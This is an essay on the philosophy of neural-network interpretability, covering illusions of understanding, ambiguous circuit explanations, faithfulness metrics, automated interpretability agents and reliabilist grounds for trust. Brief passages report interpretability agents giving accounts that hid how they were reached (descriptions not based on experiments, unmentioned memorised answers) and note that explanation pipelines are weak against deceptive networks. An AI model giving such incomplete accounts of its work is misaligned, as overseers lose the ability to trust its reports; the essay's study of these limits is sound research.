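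According to Ylikoski, participants rated their initial knowledge again after each of these stages, and the ratings fell sharply. Many were shocked by their own ignorance. This effect, the illusion of explanatory depth, was specific to explanations of how things work. People judged fairly accurately how well they knew national capitals, film plots or recipes. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

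It is less certain why the ratings fall. The usual account is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers. But in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to explain one of six devices and then rate their understanding of all six again, and the ratings of the other five fell too. In a later experiment, explaining a zipper made people report knowing less about how snow forms. Comparison groups who explained nothing helped rule out that people simply give lower ratings the second time. A loss of confidence therefore does not show which things a person fails to understand. A researcher who fails to explain one circuit from memory might become more modest about every circuit, including those they understand well.

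Keil suggested several reasons why people overrate their understanding, and they apply to attribution graphs too. People mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it, and an interactive graph keeps the details on the screen. They also confuse levels of explanation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A reader who knows what the "Texas" box contributes to an answer may feel they understand the box without knowing anything about the features inside it. Keil also noted that people rarely know what a finished explanation would look like and rarely have to produce one.

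Scientists are in some ways worse off than Keil's participants, because they have no expert explanation to compare with their own. Ylikoski also thinks that scientists can confuse understanding a theory with understanding the thing it describes. A circuit researcher could make this mistake after months of work with a replacement model, which may by then be far more familiar than the network it imitates. Ylikoski adds that, according to psychologists, people consider an event more probable once they have an explanation of how it could happen. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, which is a reason to be careful with labels written by a language model.

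In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how others can exploit the feeling of understanding. People cannot investigate everything, so they use a sense of clarity to decide when they have thought enough. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone who can produce that sense without the understanding can get people to stop inquiring too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and the simple scores that bureaucracies use in place of complicated judgements. Circuit diagrams can have the same effect even if researchers don't intend it. Researchers simplify a diagram so that people can follow it, and readers who follow it easily have little reason to ask what the simplification removed.

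### What 98 seemed to show

The experiments on 36+59 show how easily people can form a story around a striking result. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added the 9 to itself. If that were the explanation, the matching experiment on the 9 should have given 92, with the 6 added to itself, but it gave 91. They comment that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

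The graph supported a more modest prediction, that disturbing the last digits should change the end of the answer but leave its size roughly right, because the last digits and the approximate size of the sum follow separate paths. Both results fit this prediction, since 98 and 91 have the wrong last digit but are still in the nineties. The idea that a 9 would take the place of a missing 6 came from looking at the answer, not from anything in the graph.

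Several other answers would have looked equally meaningful. If Claude treated the missing 6 as zero, its answer would end in 9. If reversing the features amounted to subtracting 6, the answer would end in 3. Together with the idea that Claude doubled the 9, these simple stories cover three of the nine possible wrong endings, so a wrong digit chosen at random would match one of them a third of the time. In the second experiment, the same stories predict endings of 6, 7 and 2, but Claude's answer ended in 1.

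Another experiment counts against reading too much into the exact digits. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features that respond to the pair 6 and 9, Claude's likely answers spread over a range of about five numbers. We would expect this if the intervention mostly removed information about the last digit, rather than causing Claude to do a different sum.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

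More than one explanation of a network can pass every test that researchers apply. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is, and accept either case. The two procedures always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps.

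In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 interpretations were consistent with each circuit's activity.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching the network for neurons that could carry out each step. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

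The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When each hidden layer went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

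These totals exaggerate the number of serious rivals. Two circuits count as different even if one just includes an extra neuron. The researchers also ran each circuit by itself, so a circuit could pass even if the full network did not depend on it. The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed tests that changed the network's internal activity, which circuit researchers usually regard as their best evidence. Large language models might be less ambiguous than these tiny networks, but Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show this.

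Méloux and colleagues discuss two ways to respond when several explanations fit the same network. One is to accept them all, provided each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. The other is to set stricter requirements, such as that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

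An engineer who only needs correct predictions can sensibly take the pragmatic response, but should not then claim to know which procedure the network follows. If two explanations have passed all the same tests, the evidence supports only what they have in common, even if one feels more natural.

### A score that depends on how researchers measure it

Numbers can give a circuit story more authority than it deserves. The 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John received a faithfulness score of 87%. Researchers calculate this score by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how strongly the model still prefers the right name to the wrong one:

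score = 100 × (preference with only the circuit intact) / (preference of the full model)

A score of 100% means that the circuit gives the right name the same advantage over the wrong name as the full model does. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the advantage.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with different ablations, which are ways of disabling parts of a network. Researchers can disable whole attention heads or only the connections between them, and can replace a part's activity with its average over many sentences or with its activity on one other sentence. They can do this at every word or only where the circuit does not use that part. Depending on these choices, faithfulness scores rose above 100% or fell below zero. The median score was well over 100% when Miller and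 colleagues disabled connections and took account of word positions, which best matched the original description of the circuit.

Even the way researchers calculate the average can change the result. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one sentence and by 1 point on another, while the circuit prefers it by 2 points on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original study took the averages before calculating the percentage, which gave lower scores. Miller and colleagues also found that scores differed greatly between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual sentences.

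In a comparison of seven earlier circuit studies, no two had used exactly the same method, so a score of 87% in one and 95% in another would not show which circuit was better.

Still, the right ablation depends on the question. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program. One of its connections carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the activity on this connection with activity from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary. But setting the activity to zero destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, because replacement tests what the network needs to respond to differences between inputs, while zeroing tests what it needs to work at all.

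This also explains why some automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail. Earlier researchers had judged the methods against circuits defined by setting activity to zero, but the methods replaced activity with activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuits and to find them, and had all the methods test connections, three methods recovered the correct circuits perfectly in two such transformers. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly and report the worst cases as well as the average.

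### Convincing explanations of networks that learned nothing

Researchers can also test how easily a method produces convincing results by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods this way by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones. Some methods still produced almost the same heatmap. If one of these methods outlines a bird, the outline isn't good evidence that the network recognises birds, because the method would produce a similar outline for a network with random weights.

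Heatmaps have since become less central to interpretability research, but the same problem has appeared with features. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from language models with random weights. An automatic scoring method rated these features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Such features can still be real, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, so it can contain a direction that reliably responds to a particular word. But a clear label is not evidence that training created the feature or that the network uses it. Similarly, in Drori's nonsense task, the search found a small circuit for a rule that no model would have learned.

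Explanations can also make people more willing to trust a system without helping them judge it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved problems with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. These were not circuit explanations, so the result may not carry over to researchers who study graphs for weeks, but it is more relevant to an official who sees one finished diagram.

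### Which safeguards test a person's understanding?

Ylikoski recommends that scientists state their explanations more explicitly, including what they are trying to explain. For example, "Why did the answer end in 5 rather than 4?" is more explicit than "Why did Claude answer 95?" because it makes clear that the explanation should be about the last digits. Being explicit helps other people find gaps in an explanation. When Ylikoski wrote, nobody knew whether it also makes the feeling of understanding more reliable. He was not optimistic, because research on reading had shown that people find it hard to judge their own comprehension.

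Researchers can test an explanation method by applying it to a null model, such as a network with random weights. If the results are as convincing as those for a trained network, then a convincing result is not enough to show that an explanation is correct. This test does not check whether readers understand the explanation, so a method can pass it and produce a correct diagram that readers still cannot use.

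Independent replication protects against coding errors and lucky results. It protects less well against a misleading method, because a second group that uses the same replacement model and ablation may repeat the first group's mistake. Replication is more informative when the second group changes the method. For example, researchers cast doubt on the idea that networks add angles like the hands of a clock when they compared hundreds of networks by grouping their neurons in a new way.

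Writing down rival hypotheses addresses Trout's worry about stopping too soon, since it makes researchers keep considering alternatives. It is most useful when they can find an experiment for which the rivals predict different results. The two procedures for XOR show that such an experiment may be hard to find, even for a network with only a handful of neurons.

Only predictions fixed in advance directly test whether a person can use an explanation. They also prevent anyone from adjusting the story after seeing the answer. However, the result must be hard to guess without the explanation. It is easy to guess that Claude will add two numbers correctly, but very few people could predict what mistake it will make when researchers reverse a particular group of features.

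The doubling story about 98 would be easy to test this way. A researcher could choose twenty new sums, write down the last digit the story predicts for each, and then reverse the features for the last digit of one of the two numbers. Even if every answer ended in a wrong digit, random guesses among the nine wrong digits would match only about two of them. If fifteen of the story's predictions were right, it would deserve serious attention despite the failure with 91. If only two or three were right, the 98 was probably a coincidence.

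## Understanding by groups and machines

A researcher can show that they understand a circuit by predicting what an experiment will do to it. But if no one person has read the whole explanation, it is unclear whom to ask for the prediction. This is becoming common because laboratories divide circuit research among themselves, and AI systems have begun to label features, run experiments and write up the results.

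There are four main views of who understands in such a case. The individualist view is that only a person can understand something, so nobody understands the network until someone has grasped the explanation. Other philosophers think that a group can understand what none of its members understands, or that a person's mind can extend to the tools they use. A fourth possibility is that people in this position don't understand the network and only know from others that an explanation exists.

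### Research shared between laboratories

*The Circuits Research Landscape* describes work on attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. According to Lindsey and colleagues, participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme and EleutherAI each released a software library for making the graphs. The website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without their own equipment, and users had made more than 7,000 by 2025. The groups reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. For example, Gemma 2 2B also links Dallas to Austin partly through Texas and partly directly.

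Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so one person would need roughly four to seven years of full-time work to annotate all 7,000. If anyone understands what the graphs show as a whole, it is probably the research community.

The best-known model for this kind of group achievement comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a navy ship in the 1980s. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded the measurements, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, which the team found by a procedure that no sailor carried out alone. Similarly, one laboratory might know how to train replacement models and another how attention heads work, and together they could answer questions about a network that neither could answer separately. De Regt's account allows for this, since it is mainly about what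 scientific communities can do.

The comparison also shows that a group must bring its findings together to understand what they jointly imply. On the ship, every measurement reached the person with the chart, but graphs on a website are not automatically brought together in this way. Suppose a graph made in one laboratory shows that feature A suppresses feature B, and a graph made in another shows that a model refuses dangerous requests only when B is active. The community has the information it needs to conclude that A makes the model less safe, but it does not understand this if nobody has put the two graphs together.

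An individualist will add that once someone puts them together, that person understands, so there is no need to credit the group. This argument works for small discoveries like this one but is less convincing for large projects, where the person who states the conclusion may be unable to explain most of the steps behind it. It seems reasonable to say that a group understands a network to the extent that it can reliably answer new questions about it, whichever members contribute to the answer. Shared tools make this easier because researchers can open one another's graphs and repeat the experiments.

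They can also spread a mistake. If a replacement model breaks up a smooth arrangement of numbers into separate features, every laboratory that uses the same kind of model may find the same misleading lookup tables. Goodfire's researchers made a graph of GPT-2's computation for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number greater than 11. They found many features that respond only to a narrow range of years, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues report that these findings differ somewhat from what other researchers had found earlier with a different method, and suspect that the narrow features result from how the replacement model represents the computation.

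### Relying on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that relying on others is a normal part of knowledge. People have many true beliefs for which they could not collect the evidence in a lifetime. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Either only the community knows the result, or individuals can know it by trusting colleagues who have the evidence.

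The usual objection to knowledge based on trust is that a speaker's word alone does not seem enough to justify belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* identifies as the central difficulty. Hardwig accepts that a layperson's trust in an expert is in a sense blind, because the layperson can't assess the expert's reasons. But the layperson can often check whether the expert has been right before, whether other experts agree, and who is paying for the research.

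Hills's argument suggests that testimony alone does not give people understanding, even if it gives them knowledge. But testimony can give them an explanation to start reasoning with, as when someone reads that Claude reaches "Austin" through Texas. Much scientific understanding begins this way, with a textbook. Someone who hears only that researchers have found a circuit for naming capitals has not been given an explanation.

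Hardwig's physicists could trust their colleagues because some of them had the evidence and knew what it showed. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) considers whether an expert might need neither the evidence nor this knowledge, and whether reliably true testimony might be enough. A very modest doctor, for example, might doubt her correct diagnoses so much that she does not believe them, and therefore does not know them. An automated system might be a more extreme case, because it could produce true statements about a network even though nobody behind the system understands those statements.

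### When a tool becomes part of the mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's mind can include objects outside their body. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

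They thought this was true of only some sources of information. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically accepts what it contains. They also suggested a further condition, that he consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

A researcher who has spent weeks labelling an attribution graph meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions fairly well when she looks up one of her own labels. The user of an automated system that has labelled a million features meets them much less well, because she has never considered or accepted most of the labels. She also shouldn't accept them automatically, since many may be wrong, but under these conditions the system counts less as part of her mind the more careful she is about accepting its labels.

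Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. The objection is especially strong for understanding, which involves drawing conclusions as well as storing facts. Suppose an AI system can correctly predict how Claude's calculation would change if the sum were 36+58 instead of 36+59. Anyone with access to the system can then give the right answer without understanding the calculation, just as they could by phoning a circuit researcher.

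Tools can still help a person understand more. Someone who knows why a network adds numbers on several circles can use a calculator for the cosines and still do the reasoning herself, because she knows what she is calculating and what the result would imply.

### From labels to whole investigations

Automated systems now do some of the reasoning too. An early attempt came in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short label for every one of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Researchers have since extended the method to features and circuits. A complete pipeline, combining the stages that Barez and colleagues describe with more recent work on circuits, would have six steps:

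1. Software divides the network's activity into features.
2. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files".
3. Another model sees only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. If the score is low, the system tries a new label.
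4. A search program finds the components or features that matter for a behaviour.
5. An AI agent proposes what each of them does, changes its activity in the network, and checks whether the result fits the proposal.
6. A language model combines the findings in a report.

The 2023 study covered only the labelling and scoring. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

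Even the best scores were misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded in 64% of the cases where their labels implied they should. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. The labels also covered only half of the cases where the neurons did respond.

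A bad label can get a good score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The strongly activating passages would all contain "2000", as the label predicts. The mistake would show only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

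Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the neurons as the labels implied. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activity with the activity it has for another year should change how the network completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the network used the neurons this way. Their results concern single neurons in an old model, and later researchers have mostly labelled features instead. But two years later, Ameisen and colleagues still found people's labels more reliable than automatic ones, though they sometimes used the automatic labels as a starting point.

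### How well do AI agents explain circuits?

More recent systems let an AI agent choose the experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations were available. One transformer calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x, so given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. A perceptron layer detects each x, and an attention head then calculates the fraction.

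The agents received each circuit and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. For every component, they had to form a hypothesis, test it by intervention and describe the component's role. They then had to work out what the whole circuit does.

| Model behind the agent | Components given the right type of role | Circuits whose task it described correctly | Attempts to run code that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
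| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

There were only five types of role, such as detecting something or combining two signals. The agents did worse when they had to describe exactly what a component did, and even the best descriptions averaged only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better.

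The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini almost always formed hypotheses that fit their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude usually wrote working code but more often designed tests that missed part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own system did when it used the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network's activity, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A reader who saw only the finished descriptions could not have told which ones were based on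 experiments.

The benchmark's circuits are small and tidy, so Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated Claude's explanations correct for eight of the circuit's ten components and partly correct for the other two. Gemini, which had been best at describing the benchmark tasks, was wrong about seven. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activity was associated with it.

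Circuits that people have already explained raise a different problem, because an agent may have read the explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six tasks from published circuit studies. Its answers often agreed with the published ones, but the underlying model could also list from memory the attention heads in the well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John. The agent had never mentioned this knowledge during its investigation. It probably didn't rely on memory alone, since it did much worse when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of its experimental results.

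Choosing its own experiments did not reliably help the agent. It used its tools about 14 times per component but performed about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The human explanations were also an imperfect standard. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

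Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that does not need a human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. In all five tasks where they applied the test, the groups of heads that human experts identified did better than random groups. The agent's groups also did better than random ones, but on average worse than the experts'. The test can show that heads do the same job, but not what that job is.

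### What people can check

Barez and colleagues recommend that automated systems do the large-scale work while people set aims, investigate failures and draw conclusions. One of their reasons is that a labelling model can repeat the same mistake across every feature, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent of one another. They suggest that experts check a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic tests flagged.

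The largest replacement model of Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so 5% of its labels would be 1.5 million. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 13 years. With a random sample of only 1,000 labels, experts could estimate the share of wrong ones to within about three percentage points. But if 20% were wrong, about six million labels would be wrong, and most of them would remain unidentified. Sampling therefore helps people decide how far to rely on the pipeline but does little to help them understand the network.

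### If only AI can interpret the features

Ameisen and colleagues write that their features must be interpretable to humans, but add that "perhaps in the future it will suffice for them to be AI-interpretable". They have a practical reason to consider this, since they caught their mistakes in labelling addition features only because they could run every possible sum. They expect the problem to be much worse for behaviours such as refusals, where there may be dozens of slightly different features and no complete list of cases to check them against. They suggest that telling such features apart may require labelling methods that are better than people.

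Suppose an AI system could distinguish forty kinds of refusal feature and correctly predict the effect of suppressing any of them. An account like Hills's, which defines understanding by what someone can do, would give little reason to deny that the system understood the circuit. Beisbart's account would also require the system to have good grounds for its explanation. An agent that guesses a circuit's task without examining the network would fail that condition, even if it guessed correctly.

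People might still understand a good deal. They could know, for example, that one group of features responds to the topic of a request and another to the user's apparent intentions, and that the model refuses when both are strongly active. This explanation would be coarse, like an explanation of gas pressure that ignores the paths of individual molecules, but it would be worth having if people could use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. They might also learn some finer distinctions from examples, as the chess grandmasters seem to have done with AlphaZero's concepts.

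However, there may be no coarse explanation that predicts well. If refusals depend on small differences between all forty features, a summary in two groups will fail in the unusual cases that worry people most. People could know why they wanted an explanation, how the AI system had tested it, and what the system recommended, but not why the network refused one request and accepted another. They would depend on a machine's testimony for that. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability as having low robustness to deception, so this dependence is a serious weakness if the network, or the system explaining it, might be misleading people.

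### A correct report that its readers cannot check

Imagine a company uses a pipeline to produce a 4,000-page report on how a language model decides which requests to refuse, and every sentence in the report is true. The only practical way for the company's engineers to test it is to run the pipeline again. The report is too long for any one person to survey, so the company divides it among 40 engineers, who read 100 pages each.

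On the individualist view, nobody understands how the model decides, though the group might still understand it collectively. If a colleague asks what would happen to refusals in Swahili, the engineers could look for relevant passages in the report and combine them. If they can work out an answer that isn't already there, the group has some understanding. If they can only find sentences and repeat them, the group understands no more than the researcher who memorised the addition diagram. They could put the question to the pipeline, but they would only get another correct answer they could not explain. If they had good reason to trust the pipeline, they would know how the model works, but only in the sense that Hardwig's trusting scientists know their colleagues' results.

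The example is less stable than it first appears, because people who can use a report can usually check part of it. Kästner and Crook describe grasping an element of a system as using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete other tasks. Suppose an engineer infers from page 212 that suppressing a certain feature will make the model accept disguised requests for malware but not open ones. She can test this by suppressing the feature, and if the prediction holds, she has evidence for that page that does not depend on trusting the pipeline. If readers could not check a report even in this way, they probably could not reason with it either.

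The exception is a reader without access to the network, such as an outside regulator. The regulator might follow page 212 and draw the right conclusion, but be unable to test it. On Strevens's 2013 account, the regulator would still understand this part of the model, since the explanation is correct and the regulator grasps it. Beisbart would first ask what justifies the regulator in accepting the explanation. The regulator could get that justification from access to the network, but not from a longer report.

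### Borrowed understanding and public trust

Most people will never see such a report, but they may hear that one exists. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) tested how hearing that scientists understand something affects people's sense of their own understanding. They described unfamiliar natural phenomena, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that they did not yet. Nobody received an explanation, yet people rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood.

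The effect was small. Brown University (2016), where Sloman works, reports that the first experiment had 69 participants and that ratings were generally low in both conditions. But the effect appeared in all four experiments, and Fullerton, Sloman and Chan later found it in China as well (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*). The effect disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People apparently count others' knowledge as partly their own only if they think they can access it.

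According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*, Sloman sees the result as a consequence of the division of labour, in which some people are lawyers and others can repair a car. People can sensibly rely on others in this way without feeling that they understand what the others know.

If the finding applies to AI, news that researchers have traced a model's thoughts could make people feel they understand the model slightly better, even if they learn nothing about how it works. Publishing the graphs might strengthen this feeling, because people would know they could look at them, although very few would. Publishing them is still worthwhile, because other researchers need them to find mistakes. The experiments measured people's sense of understanding, not their trust, so it is only a guess that the public would trust an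 AI system more after hearing that experts understood it.

Such trust could be reasonable if the experts really understood the system and people had chosen the right experts. Sloman told Medical Xpress (2016) that people who depend on a community's knowledge need to know which of its members to rely on. On environmental questions, for instance, scientists without financial conflicts may be a better choice than industry groups. The best-known circuit studies of Claude come from Anthropic, which sells it. Outsiders can use the shared tools to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, whose weights are public, but not on Claude 3.5 Haiku unless Anthropic gives them access to its weights.

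## Reliability or insight as the ground for trusting a network

A regulator who cannot check a report about a network might do better to ignore the report and ask how often the network is right. People trust calculators, weather forecasts and most medicines because of their track records. If a good record is enough, a hospital can reasonably trust a network that nobody understands, and circuit research matters less for trust than it may seem.

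### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of this view, computational reliabilism, holds that indicators of an algorithm's reliability can justify trust in its results without insight into its workings. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept Humphreys's claim that most simulations are essentially opaque to people, but deny that this leaves people without good grounds for believing the results.

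Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine can make one good cup by luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to simulations. A researcher who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it has a justified belief, even if nobody could follow all the simulation's steps.

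Goldman does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think science needs more than this, because researchers have to give reasons for trusting their methods. They describe four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis. If several different models give the same result, it is less likely to be a product of one model's assumptions.
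3. A history of successes and failures. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not.
4. Expert knowledge. Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results to expect.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other assumed much more even mixing within each area. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second made the epidemic 5% to 10% larger, so the comparison supports the timing better than the size. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak indicator by itself and verification and validation stronger ones, but they offer no way to measure the difference.

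*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical AI. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends it to machine learning more generally and sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by scientists and other communities. Reliability here means a tendency to give correct outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", including cases that have not yet come up.

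High accuracy is therefore not enough. Durán discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because nothing connects its categories to accepted theories or evidence about crime. That seems right, and knowing that the network receives only pictures of faces is enough to see it, without a circuit explanation.

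### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency cannot provide what reliability provides. Suppose a classifier identifies types of skin cancer from photographs, and a second program explains its answers by the size, shape and colour of the mole. Their argument against relying on the second program runs roughly as follows:

1. The explanation gives a physician reason to trust the classifier only if the physician has reason to trust the second program.
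2. The second program may be just as opaque, and it may ignore something that matters to the classifier.
3. If trust requires transparency, someone must therefore explain the second program, which takes a third.
4. The same question then arises about the third program, and so on.
5. Transparency therefore moves the problem from the classifier to the tool that explains it.

The first two steps fit attribution graphs well. A replacement model is itself a large trained network, and nobody can tell from the graph alone whether it imitates the original properly.

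The third step is the weak one, because circuit researchers need not accept that all trust requires transparency. They can suppress features in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. If such predictions usually succeed, they have grounds for trusting the graph without understanding every part of the replacement model. A reliabilist should welcome this reasoning, since reliabilists apply it to the classifier. The regress argument therefore works mainly against someone who wants transparency at every level.

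Reliabilism also faces a regress. Durán and Formanek point out that nobody should trust a simulation of Schelling's segregation model if the program that is supposed to randomize the starting positions fails to do so. Trust in the simulation depends on a chain of reliable processes, and they admit they cannot say where it ends. In practice, both sides stop at some test that people accept for the time being.

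A separate objection, and a harder one to answer, is that someone can know exactly how a network reaches an output and still have no reason to believe it. A complete circuit for Wu and Zhang's network might explain how it measures the curve of a mouth, but it would not be evidence that the curve of a mouth has anything to do with crime. Durán similarly calls it circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. Insight could still give people a good reason to reject an output, and it may often be more useful for withdrawing trust than for granting it.

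### What a good record leaves open

The main argument for insight, which Kästner and Crook also make, is that a network's record of success covers only some of the cases that may arise. A system with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

A hospital can estimate a classifier's error rate from a sample of patients, as a polling company does with voters, so the number of possible inputs is a weaker objection than it looks. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen patients, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 mistakes in a million patients. The main difficulty is that conditions can change, because the estimate holds only while later patients resemble those in the sample.

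Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of an Ariane 5 rocket that was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software converted a number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767, and on Ariane 5 the number exceeded that limit. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, but someone who knew the limit and the new rocket's velocity could have predicted the failure before launch.

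Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have caught the error, and he counts verification among the indicators of reliability. But formal verification examines how the program works, so at least one of the reliabilist's indicators depends on insight, and the two positions are closer than they sound. Verifying a trained network is much harder because no programmer wrote down the limits.

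Durán's article is a reply to a late objection from Humphreys that a single very serious error can destroy trust in an algorithm even if it hardly changes the error rate. For example, a face-recognition program that helps the police might identify thousands of people correctly and then place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán argues that people should find out which indicator failed. If the program measures distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, its good record is no longer relevant when people start wearing masks. Those who rely on the program should then suspend their trust until the masks disappear or someone adapts it.

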